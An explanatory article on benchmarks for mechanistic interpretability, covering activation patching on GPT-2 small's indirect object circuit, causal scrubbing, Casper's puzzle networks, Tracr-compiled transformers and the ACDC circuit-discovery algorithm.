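# Benchmarks for mechanistic interpretability: how they work, what they found and what they changed

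## Background: common tasks, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Training sets the network's millions or billions of numbers automatically, so its developers get a working program without a description of how it works. Researchers look for parts of the network that carry out a recognizable step of a task, then alter those parts and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Since 2023 they have also built benchmarks, which are shared tests for scoring and comparing the methods used to find such parts.

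### The common task framework

The pattern for such tests comes largely from speech recognition. Mark Liberman recounts the history in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, wrote in a journal letter that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems whose success or failure taught nobody anything definite. After the letter, most American companies and universities left speech recognition or worked only on very limited problems. When DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, started a new speech programme in 1986, its manager Charles Wayne gave every participating group the same fixed task, the same training and test data, and one automatic score defined beforehand.

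In its full form the common task framework has three parts:

- public data, from which every competitor works;
- one agreed score, which a computer can calculate without anyone's judgement;
- a hidden test set, which a neutral referee keeps back and runs each entry on, so that no team can tune its system to the answers.

For DARPA's machine translation work the US standards institute, NIST, prepared the hidden data and acted as referee.

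Liberman recalls that researchers at first complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But newcomers could now enter the field with a ready-made problem and the data to work on it, and funders could see error rates fall a little each year. Over several decades, many small improvements added up to usable speech recognition without any major breakthrough. Liberman admires this approach, however, and we can't observe how speech recognition would have developed without common tasks. Computers also became much faster over the same decades.

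A common task needs a correct answer for every test item. In speech recognition, a person can provide the answer by listening to the recording and writing down the words. Nobody can simply write down the correct description of how a trained network works internally, which is one reason interpretability long had no common tasks.

### The indirect object task

An English speaker would continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called the task of choosing that name indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, does it. They chose the task because it occurs in natural English but follows a simple rule, which is to give whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. It has become one of the field's most studied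 tasks. The example with the apple comes from *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) that includes the task.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, reports logits for a close variant of the sentence, in which John gives a bottle of milk. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a difference of 2.74. Since a token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit, "Mary" is about 15 times as likely as "John" (70% against 4.5%). Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences.

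*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives two reasons to measure the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John" rather than the probability of "Mary", which is easier to grasp. First, part of the network may raise the scores of all names equally. This doesn't affect the choice between Mary and John, and subtracting cancels it out. Second, other parts make the right answer less likely, and probability can miss their effect. In one of the paper's experiments, the altered prompt had already reduced the probability of the right name to 0.03, so these parts could lower it only slightly further.

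GPT-2 small's measured accuracy on the task depends on the scoring method. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranks the right name above the other one in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the model's mistakes, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The figures differ probably because the audit requires the right name to rank above every other token, including reasonable continuations such as "the" and "them".

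### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers) and passes the vectors through 12 layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the stream to a shared memory. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any one part of the model added to it.

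Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention block in this model has 12 attention heads, which makes 144 across all layers. A head moves information between positions. At the word "to", for example, it gives weights to the earlier tokens, reads from those with large weights (it "attends" to them) and adds a transformed copy of what it read to the stream at "to". The MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits. An internal vector, or activation, is any list of numbers computed along the way, such as the stream at some point, the output of one head or the output of an MLP layer.

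A circuit is the part of a model that carries out one task, described as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the paths between them. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect objects. In outline, several heads detect at the second "John" that this name has already occurred. At "to", four "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) use that signal to steer the attention of later heads, the "name movers", away from John. The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Researchers number layers and the heads within them from zero, so head 8.6, one of the four S-inhibition heads, is head 6 of layer 8.

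### Patching one head

To find out whether head 8.6 matters, a researcher replaces its output with the output it has on another input and looks at the logit difference. This is activation patching, and the other input is the counterfactual input. Here a suitable one is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". One word has changed, and the right answer is now "John". The experiment takes three runs:

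1. Run the model on the original sentence and note the logit difference, always as "Mary" minus "John". For a pair of sentences of this kind, TransformerLens records 3.34.
2. Run it on the counterfactual and store the output of head 8.6. The difference is now −3.20, because the model prefers "John".
3. Run it on the original again, but overwrite the output of head 8.6 with the stored one. Let all later layers compute as usual, and note the difference again.

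Suppose the third run gives 2.00. (This number is invented for the illustration; the other two are measured.) The share of the distance that the patch has covered is then

(3.34 − 2.00) / (3.34 − (−3.20)) = 1.34 / 6.54 ≈ 0.20.

A value of 0 means that swapping this head's output changes nothing, and a value of 1 means that swapping it alone moves the model all the way to the counterfactual answer. The researcher repeats this for all 144 heads and averages the results over many sentences.

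The patch can also go the other way, from the original run into the counterfactual run. Patching into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching into the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. If C requires both, corrupting either one in the original run breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in the counterfactual run does not bring it back. If either one is enough for C, restoring one in the counterfactual run brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one in the original run does no damage.

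When C needs both inputs, repairing A alone gives a null result even though A carries relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, gets this case wrong when it says that if repairing a component leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else. Redundancy causes a similar error when components are disabled, because a component that matters can seem unimportant if others compensate for its loss. This occurs in real models. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, since other heads took over the copying.

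The counterfactual determines what patching can reveal. The table adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the sentence with the apple, where Mary is the right answer and the first name mentioned.

| Counterfactual | What changes | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | the right name and its place | parts that handle either one |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | the right name, but not its place | parts that handle the name itself |
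| Mary and John …, Alice gave | no name occurs twice | parts that depend on the repetition |
| Alice and Bob …, Charlie gave | all the names | all parts relevant to the task |

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of redirecting it. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the component's usual output. They therefore preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference inputs. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that a name appears in a certain position, but not which name it was. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on a different input, which is the same operation as activation patching.

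The argument for real counterfactuals is that they give the model only vectors it could actually produce. Zhang and Nanda compared them with random noise, which some earlier work had added to the model's input vectors. On normal sentences, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference when the researchers had swapped a name, but only about half when they had added noise. They call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that noise damages the mechanism as well as removing the information.

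### Interchange interventions

Patching head 8.6 shows that the head matters, but not what information it carries. The head could carry the giver's name ("avoid John") or the giver's position in the opening clause ("avoid the second name"). The counterfactual with Mary as the giver changes both, so this patch can't distinguish between them.

An interchange intervention can separate them. Heimersheim and Nanda list the term as a synonym of activation patching, but in the stricter sense the researcher makes the same swap in both the network and a causal model, a small explicit program that is supposed to describe what the network does. For this task, a causal model could have two variables besides its input: P, the giver's place in the opening clause (first or second), and O, the output, which is the name in the other place. In the sentence with the apple, P is "second" and O is "Mary".

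Now take as the source of the swap "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave an apple to", where P is "first". If one puts that value into the causal model while it processes the sentence about Mary and John, the output becomes the name in second place, "John". The researcher then copies the internal vector that supposedly holds P from the source run into the network's run on the original sentence. If the network also switches to "John", the two agree on this pair. In general, for an original input *b*, a source *s* and an internal vector *h*, the hypothesis requires that

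causal model(*b*, with P set to its value on *s*) = network(*b*, with *h* set to its value on *s*)

for many pairs of *b* and *s*. Mueller and colleagues count a variable as a faithful summary of a component when interventions on the two have the same effect. A rival causal model in which the variable is the giver's name makes a different prediction here. Ruling out "Alice" does nothing to choose between Mary and John, so the network should have no reason to switch to "John".

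Wang and colleagues ran a test close to this one by patching the heads that detect the repeated name. Patching in outputs from sentences with the name in a different place lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore seem to pass on mainly the name's place. Further on, at the S-inhibition heads, both the name and its place mattered, the place more than the name.

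### Features and sparse autoencoders

These swaps move the whole output of a head, which may carry several things at once. A feature is a direction in an internal vector that corresponds to one property of the input, such as "the giver's name came first". Networks seem to store many more features than they have neurons (single numbers in an MLP layer) by letting the features overlap. This is called superposition. Sawant and Krejčí explain that, as a result, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

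A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to undo this overlap. It rewrites an internal vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ, with nearly all of the *f* equal to zero.

The dictionary usually has many more directions *d* than *x* has numbers. The training rewards a close copy of *x* built from few directions, whether or not those directions match concepts. Researchers hope the directions will be features, but they have to check that separately.

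### Localization, explanation and ground truth

Finding that head 8.6 affects the choice of name is localization. An explanation would add that the head passes on the position of the repeated name and that later heads use this to attend elsewhere. Several explanations can fit the same localization, as the two causal models show. Zhang and Nanda treat localization as a key step towards understanding a model. It is also easier to score than an explanation, because one list of heads or edges can be compared with another.

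That comparison still needs a correct list. Ground truth is the correct explanation of a network, known because someone built the network or trained it to work that way. For the indirect object task, it would include the heads and connections that perform the task and what each of them carries. Mueller and colleagues point out that the list of connections alone would be enough to compute precision (the share of a method's findings that are right) and recall (the share of the true connections that it finds).

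No such list exists for GPT-2 small. The 26 heads are a careful hypothesis with known gaps. Wang and colleagues did not study the MLP layers in detail, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP layer after the first is disabled. Zhang and Nanda had little else to check their own patching against. When they swapped the giver's name and used the logit difference as the score, their sweep flagged only one of the three name movers. They reasonably attributed the misses to the sweep, because nearly all their variants found all three when they changed the other two names instead. But they were checking their results against a circuit that came from earlier patching experiments on the same model.

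## Why interpretability went so long without common tasks

Interpretability lacked common benchmarks even when many researchers were working on it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) reported that Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications on interpretable machine learning from the previous five years, but they found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to benchmark it. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed over 300 works, mostly on the internals of neural networks, and reported that there were still no widely accepted benchmarks.

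### No answer key and no standard network

Researchers had no correct description of a trained network to compare their explanations against, so they had to test them indirectly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists examples of such tests. One group tested its explanation of how part of an image network detects curves by replacing that part with a simple handmade version. Another ran its circuit-finding tool on a toy model that implements a known algorithm. These tests can be convincing, but they take a lot of expert time, and the handmade curve detector tests only a single explanation of part of one network.

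Biologists handle a similar problem by concentrating on a few species, such as the fruit fly, so that each laboratory can check its results against earlier work. Sharkey and colleagues note that interpretability researchers had not agreed on an equivalent network to study. Ideally it would be open, need little computing power to run and be representative of other networks. Its training would also be repeatable, with public data and several copies trained from different random starting points. GPT-2 and a small transformer that does modular addition became popular subjects, but they meet only some of these conditions.

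### Each study brought its own test

Most results came as case studies of a single behaviour, and researchers designed the test along with the study. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes several examples from work of that period:

- To check where GPT-2 stores a fact, one group replaced the activations of the neurons involved and saw the model behave as if an edited version of the fact were true.
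- A study of induction heads, which continue patterns that have appeared earlier in a text, offered six separate lines of evidence.
- In the modular addition model, researchers deleted the frequencies that they thought it used. The error rose sharply, while deleting other frequencies at random had no effect.
- For the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues averaged out everything outside their circuit and measured what was left.

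Each of these is a sensible test of its own claim, but nobody can tell from the results whether the induction heads are better understood than the stored facts, or which group had the better method.

Researchers also chose which behaviours to study. Räuker and colleagues complain that many papers show one very successful application, often in a toy model, and ask for tests on tasks picked at random or by an adversary. Critics call choosing convenient cases "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Sharkey and colleagues say this arguably describes much of the field's work, citing the indirect object task as an example. Attempts to explain arbitrary circuits have been less successful.

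### Disagreement about what an explanation is for

A common task needs one score, but people who want explanations for different reasons may not accept the same score. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, someone who asks why a bank rejected a particular loan application needs the reasons for that decision, while a scientist studying how galaxies form wants general patterns. A doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, but the scientist may have days. Räuker and colleagues say benchmarks were missing partly because aims varied this much and new techniques appeared so quickly.

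Researchers also used terms inconsistently. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, and admits that even its own authors find the literature hard to follow. The problem persisted in research on language models. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) points out that some methods aim to understand a model and others to control it, with no standard applications for assessing them.

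### Explanations that only looked right

Some methods became popular before anyone had checked them properly. One example is saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its relevance to a network's classification. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks like a good explanation, and Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that visual appeal had often guided the design of these methods.

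They ran two tests. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back to the first, and redrew the map at each stage. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as they destroy that learning. The maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation didn't change at all. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after they randomized many layers. But when they distinguished pixels that counted for the answer from pixels that counted against it, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

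For the second test they shuffled the labels of the training images, so the networks could only memorize them. The networks reached over 95% accuracy in training but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant. A plain edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, produced pictures strikingly similar to those from some saliency methods.

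Of the tested methods, only plain gradients and GradCAM fully passed, according to a later summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). GradCAM uses the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network and its training, so even a map of noise computed from the network's weights would pass. The checks could therefore rule out bad methods but couldn't rank the ones that passed.

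Mechanistic interpretability uses interventions, which give stronger evidence than pictures, but it had similar trouble. Sharkey and colleagues report that simple early circuits turned out to be unfaithful to the models they described. They also describe a dispute about patching only part of an internal vector, along directions found by a search algorithm. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that this can create the illusion of a mechanism, and Wu and colleagues contested the finding. Neither side could settle the dispute by checking against a known description of how the network works.

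### The calls for benchmarks

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that most evaluation relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of testing:

- *Application-grounded*: experts do their real work with the explanations, for example doctors diagnosing patients.
- *Human-grounded*: ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation.
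- *Functionally grounded*: a computer calculates a proxy for quality, such as how few variables the explanation uses, and no people take part.

They also called for public collections of problems, like those that already existed for classification. But they wanted problems in which a person has to use the explanation, and they acknowledged that needing human assessors would make such collections harder to build. A contest with an automatic score fits only the functionally grounded level. They considered that level most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy, although they also allowed it for methods that are not yet mature.

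Räuker and colleagues were blunter, calling the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive". In their view, researchers often treated hypotheses as conclusions. If a picture of what activates a neuron looks like a dog, that is a reason to test whether the neuron detects dogs. A correct prediction about new images is somewhat better evidence, and the best evidence would be using the finding for something practical, such as repairing the network. They proposed ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that drove progress in image recognition, as a model for the field. They also suggested hiding flaws in networks for others to find, which became the basis of later contests with implanted "trojans".

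Stephen Casper, an author of that survey, continued the criticism in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of blog posts that began in February 2023. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, published the same year, he restated his complaint that researchers kept choosing convenient models and tasks, and that the field therefore had no big wins and hardly any tools that could compete in real engineering.

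These demands came from fewer people than you would expect from the number of papers. Been Kim co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the saliency checks, and Casper also co-wrote the 2025 review. Still, the saliency results don't depend on anyone's opinion about benchmarks, and the field's defenders could not name a shared test that Casper had overlooked.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wanted to replace improvised tests with a standard procedure for checking an explanation. Its method, causal scrubbing, starts from a hypothesis about which component computes what, then replaces the model's activations in all the ways that should preserve its behavior if the hypothesis is true.

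Take a network that reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their answers and C is irrelevant. Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7). The hypothesis then permits several swaps:

- A's output may come from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3.
- B's output may not come from that run, since 0 is not greater than 3, but it may come from a run on (1, 9, 2).
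- C's output may come from any run at all.

The algorithm works backwards from the output, picks permitted replacements at random and applies them all in the same run. The interchange interventions described earlier change a variable and check for the predicted change in the output. Causal scrubbing keeps the supposed variables fixed, changes everything else and checks that the behaviour survives. The result is a percentage:

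share recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss),

where the loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are. A perfect explanation would score 100%.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The team had found three important attention heads and hypothesized that two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The hypothesis recovered 88% when it included details about how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it instead included details about the third head, and 72% when it included both. The simple textbook account of induction in a two-layer language model recovered only 35%. The team raised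 this to 86% by allowing for further paths through the model, such as heads that compare three consecutive tokens rather than one.

The induction result is valuable because it shows that a widely accepted explanation was seriously incomplete. But the parenthesis results show why the percentage can't be used to rank hypotheses. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so it tends to score lower than a vague one. At the extreme, the bare claim that the whole network matters would permit no damaging replacements and get a perfect score. The test's developers also acknowledge that it can accept a false hypothesis, for instance when two properties always occur together in the data or when the researcher has left out a component that works against the behaviour.

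The score also applies only to one hypothesis about one behaviour. To compare two methods of finding circuits, researchers would have had to apply both to the same networks and score hypotheses of similar detail. Redwood gave researchers a way to test their own explanations but did not set up such a comparison, and few researchers used the method. In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, co-author Buck Shlegeris attributed this partly to the effort of implementing the method and partly to the fact that it "makes your explanations look bad". Another commenter replied that people had used it with decent success on toy models. Shlegeris had concluded that faithful explanations of realistic models were out of reach, and his team stopped working on interpretability a few months after the study.

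His remark about looking bad suggests another obstacle. Scientists have little reason to adopt a test voluntarily if it makes their own results look worse. Speech researchers in DARPA's programme also disliked constant testing, but there the agency set the test.

### Casper's two networks

Casper tried to get researchers to work on problems they had not chosen themselves. In February 2023 he published two small trained networks without revealing the rules he had used to label their training data. The task was to recover each rule from the network and explain the mechanism. On 9 May Stefan Heimersheim posted a solution to the first puzzle, and he and Marius Hobbhahn solved the second, with reservations, later that month. Each puzzle took about 24 working hours.

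The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn traced its decisions to a layer of 200 neurons. They found 48 neurons that respond to images resembling a particular picture of a "1", 31 that respond to images resembling its negative, and 121 that do nothing useful. The network puts an image in class 1 if either of the first two groups responds strongly enough. When they tested this account with causal scrubbing, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

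They expressed the rule as a sum over pixels, Σ *x*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ − ½), where *x* is the image and *t* is the picture of the "1". Images with a middling sum belong to class 0. Casper had used a different formula, the total difference in brightness Σ |*x*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ|, again with middling values in class 0. For a picture made only of black and white pixels (0 and 1), the two are equivalent, because

Σ |*x*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ| = Σ *t*ᵢ − 2 Σ *x*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ − ½).

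Casper accepted the answer, but a program that compared the two formulas as text would have marked it wrong. This illustrates how hard it is to score explanations automatically.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that assigned pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 to one of two classes. The secret rule that defined the classes was a short program that added and subtracted points according to squares, square roots and a remainder. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found nothing like this program inside the network. The attention layer hardly mattered, since fixing its weights at their average values left the network's answer unchanged for 92.9% of pairs. The network had stored two rough maps of the number grid, and it answered "1" where both maps exceeded a threshold. It had memorized the shapes in its training data and filled in the gaps between them. The two researchers argued that nobody could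 recover the original program from the network because it had never learned it.

Casper declared the second puzzle solved "with an asterisk". He took the result as evidence against the hope that networks generally contain neat programs for researchers to find, though one toy network can't support much of a generalization. The puzzle also exposed a flaw in the contest. Casper knew the rule behind the labels but not how the network worked, so he had no known answer against which to check explanations of its mechanism. Later benchmark designers avoided this problem by compiling a known program directly into a network's weights or by training a network to contain a chosen circuit.

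The two puzzles did not become a standing task. There were only two, Casper had to judge the entries, and each answer became public once someone had found it. He regretted publishing a hint for the first puzzle after one person used it to find the rule without any mechanistic interpretability. More importantly, he did not want toy networks to be the future standard, and he next planned a contest to find trojans in networks trained on ImageNet.

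The format continued as practice material. Alejandro Acelas designed three further challenges with public models, automatic scoring and a held-out test set. These have most of the parts of a common task, but he meant them for practice rather than for comparing methods. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series running in 2026, readers likewise work out what algorithm a small network has learned.

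### The case for waiting

Some researchers thought that people working in a young science should explore before committing to demanding tests. A commenter on Casper's retrospective described toy problems as "especially suitable as a playground for novel approaches that are not yet mature". The commenter called mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic" and suggested that it might be "in a geocentric era waiting for heliocentrism to be invented". A new idea often performs poorly at first, so a demanding contest could eliminate it before anyone has worked out the details. The commenter still wanted a robust standard set of small problems. Casper replied that toy problems and convenient choices had helped make the field unproductive.

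The field's history gives some support to the argument for waiting. Early circuit research treated attention heads and MLP layers as the units of a network, while later work often used directions found by sparse autoencoders. Sharkey and colleagues consider both imperfect ways of dividing a network into parts. A contest with rules set in 2022 would probably have scored lists of heads, so a team with a better way of dividing the network might have been unable to enter.

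The history of saliency maps supports the opposite view. Researchers explored freely for years before finding that widely used methods ignored what the network had learned. A simple check would have revealed this much earlier, without requiring agreement on a final definition of a good explanation. Small networks with known answers could be a compromise, because testing immature methods on them takes few resources and can still show that some fail.

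## Networks built or trained to contain a known circuit

Researchers can avoid the flaw in Casper's contest by writing the mechanism first and then turning it into a network. In January 2023 a team at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares interpretability research without such models to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

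### Writing the program

Tracr takes programs written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what a transformer can compute. Each RASP operation works on all positions at once, as a transformer does, so a program can't step through a text one token at a time. A program starts with two sequences: *tokens*, which is the input, and *indices*, which numbers the positions from zero. For the input "xacx", *tokens* is x, a, c, x and *indices* is 0, 1, 2, 3.

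A program builds new sequences from them with three kinds of operation:

- An *elementwise* operation changes the value at each position separately. Multiplying *indices* by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9.
- *Select* compares every position with every other one and marks which positions each of them should read from.
- *Aggregate* averages the values at the marked positions.

Elementwise operations roughly correspond to MLP layers. *Select* corresponds to an attention head's pattern, and *aggregate* to what the head does with the tokens it attends to.

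Lindner and colleagues use a three-line program as their main example. At each position, it computes what share of the tokens so far are "x".

| Line of the program | Result on "xacx" |
|---|---|
| is_x = (tokens == "x") | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| prevs = select(indices, indices, <=) | each position marks itself and all earlier ones |
| frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x) | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

At the "c", for example, the program averages the first three values of *is_x* (1, 0 and 0) and gets 1/3. At the last position, it averages all four and gets 1/2.

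### From the program to the weights

Tracr represents the program as a graph and works out every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then translates each operation into an MLP layer or an attention head and arranges these in layers so that each result is computed before another operation uses it. Each variable gets its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and keeps it throughout the network. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

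The residual stream for the example program has 14 dimensions. Twelve of them encode the token at each position, the position itself, and a constant 1 that the layers use in their arithmetic. The other two hold *is_x* and *frac_prevs*. Tracr stores a number as a length along one direction. It stores a category, such as the identity of a token, by giving each possible value its own direction and setting the direction for the actual value to 1.

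When the compiled network reads "xacx", an MLP layer first writes a 1 in the *is_x* direction wherever the token is "x". An attention head then has to compute the averages. Its weights give a score of 1 to each pair of positions that *select* has marked and 0 to every other pair, and Tracr multiplies these scores by 100. A head turns scores into attention weights by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. At the "a", the scores for the four tokens are 100, 100, 0 and 0, so the weights are

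*e*¹⁰⁰ / (2*e*¹⁰⁰ + 2) ≈ 1/2 for "x" and "a", and practically 0 for the other two.

The head therefore adds ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ to the stream in the *frac_prevs* direction, which is the right answer. Tracr also puts a start marker in front of every input. A position that selects nothing attends to this marker, because the weights of a real attention head must add up to 1.

The program needs only one MLP layer and one attention head. But the architecture always starts with an attention layer and alternates between attention and MLP layers, so the compiled network also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing. If a method includes either of these in its circuit, the circuit is definitely wrong.

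The team also compiled programs that sort numbers and check whether brackets balance. RASP can't describe everything that happens in a language model, because a RASP program returns one definite output, whereas the circuits in language models often make some tokens more likely and others less likely.

### Compressing a compiled network

Trained networks let features overlap, and compiled ones keep them apart. To see what overlap would look like in a network with known variables, Lindner and colleagues forced the example network to work with a smaller residual stream. They added a matrix that compresses the stream whenever a layer writes to it and expands it again whenever a layer reads from it. They trained only this matrix and left all other weights alone. The training minimized

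error in the final output + Σ (original output of each layer − compressed output of that layer)².

The sum over layers rewards the compressed network for going through the same intermediate steps as the original.

The compressed network needed only six dimensions to do the task about as well as the original did with 14. The researchers could also check how a version with eight dimensions stored each variable. The directions for the token "x", *is_x* and *frac_prevs* mostly kept separate dimensions. The directions for "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, because the program never needs to distinguish these letters. The directions for the positions overlapped, which does little harm because only one of them is active at a time. Earlier work on superposition in smaller networks had found the same pattern. The new finding was that *is_x* and the token "x" shared some of their space, presumably because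 they carry almost the same information.

For each number, the sorting program counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, and then moves it there. The compiled network stores the place as a category, with a separate direction for each possible place. After compression the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. It seems to have switched to storing the place as a single number, so the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly. Gradient descent had changed the mechanism even though the training rewarded the network for keeping every intermediate result, so anyone who plants a circuit by training has to check that it is still there afterwards.

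### A search algorithm and its first test

Compiled networks soon served to test a method. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the slowest part of circuit research, in which people patch one connection after another. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), begins with the full graph of the model and removes edges from it:

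1. Choose a set of inputs, a corrupted partner for each of them, and a threshold τ.
2. Start at the output and take one of the edges that lead into it. Replace what this edge carries with the value from the corrupted input.
3. If the output moves away from that of the full model by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
4. After testing all the edges into a node, go to the next node further back, until none are left.

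ACDC measures the distance between outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, *D*, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. It removes an edge when

*D*(full model, circuit without the edge) − *D*(full model, circuit with the edge) < τ.

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. The algorithm never restores an edge it has removed, so the result can also depend on the order in which it tests the edges. It also has to start again for every new task. *MechRL* (2026), a successor, trains an agent to remove the edges, and this agent can find circuits for behaviours outside its training.

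ACDC's results on GPT-2 small looked good. For sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. For the indirect object task, one run took eight minutes and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed. That run missed the heads that work against the right answer. With a much lower threshold, ACDC found them, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not described. These extra heads may be mistakes, or the human researchers may have overlooked them. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by people probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

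Compiled networks don't have this problem. Conmy and colleagues used two: the one that computes the share of "x", whose true circuit has 10 edges, and one that reverses a list, whose true circuit has 15. They compared ACDC with two older methods. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. Each setting of a method gives one circuit, which includes some fraction of the true circuit's edges and some fraction of the other edges. Plotting the first fraction against the second for all settings gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing.

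| Method | Replacement value | AUC, share of "x" | AUC, reversing a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | zero | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ACDC | value on corrupted input | 0.679 | 0.200 |
| Subnetwork probing | zero | 0.829 | 0.801 |
| Subnetwork probing | value on corrupted input | 0.525 | 0.193 |
| Head importance | either | 0.679 | 0.577 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. It did badly when it used activations from corrupted inputs, although its score of 0.200 does not necessarily mean it was worse than guessing, because the researchers joined the points of each curve pessimistically. They also had to scramble the position information in the corrupted inputs, because every list has the same positions and ACDC could not otherwise detect the parts of the network that depend only on position.

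### What a pass on a compiled network is worth

The choice of replacement value had the opposite effect on GPT-2 small, where ACDC scored 0.869 on the indirect object task with corrupted inputs and only 0.539 with zeros. A researcher who had tuned the algorithm on the two compiled networks would have picked the worse setting for GPT-2. The GPT-2 scores rely on a circuit that people found by patching, so they may favour methods that patch in a similar way. Still, the reversal could plausibly be due to a difference between the networks, since zero means that a component contributes nothing in a compiled network but not in a trained one.

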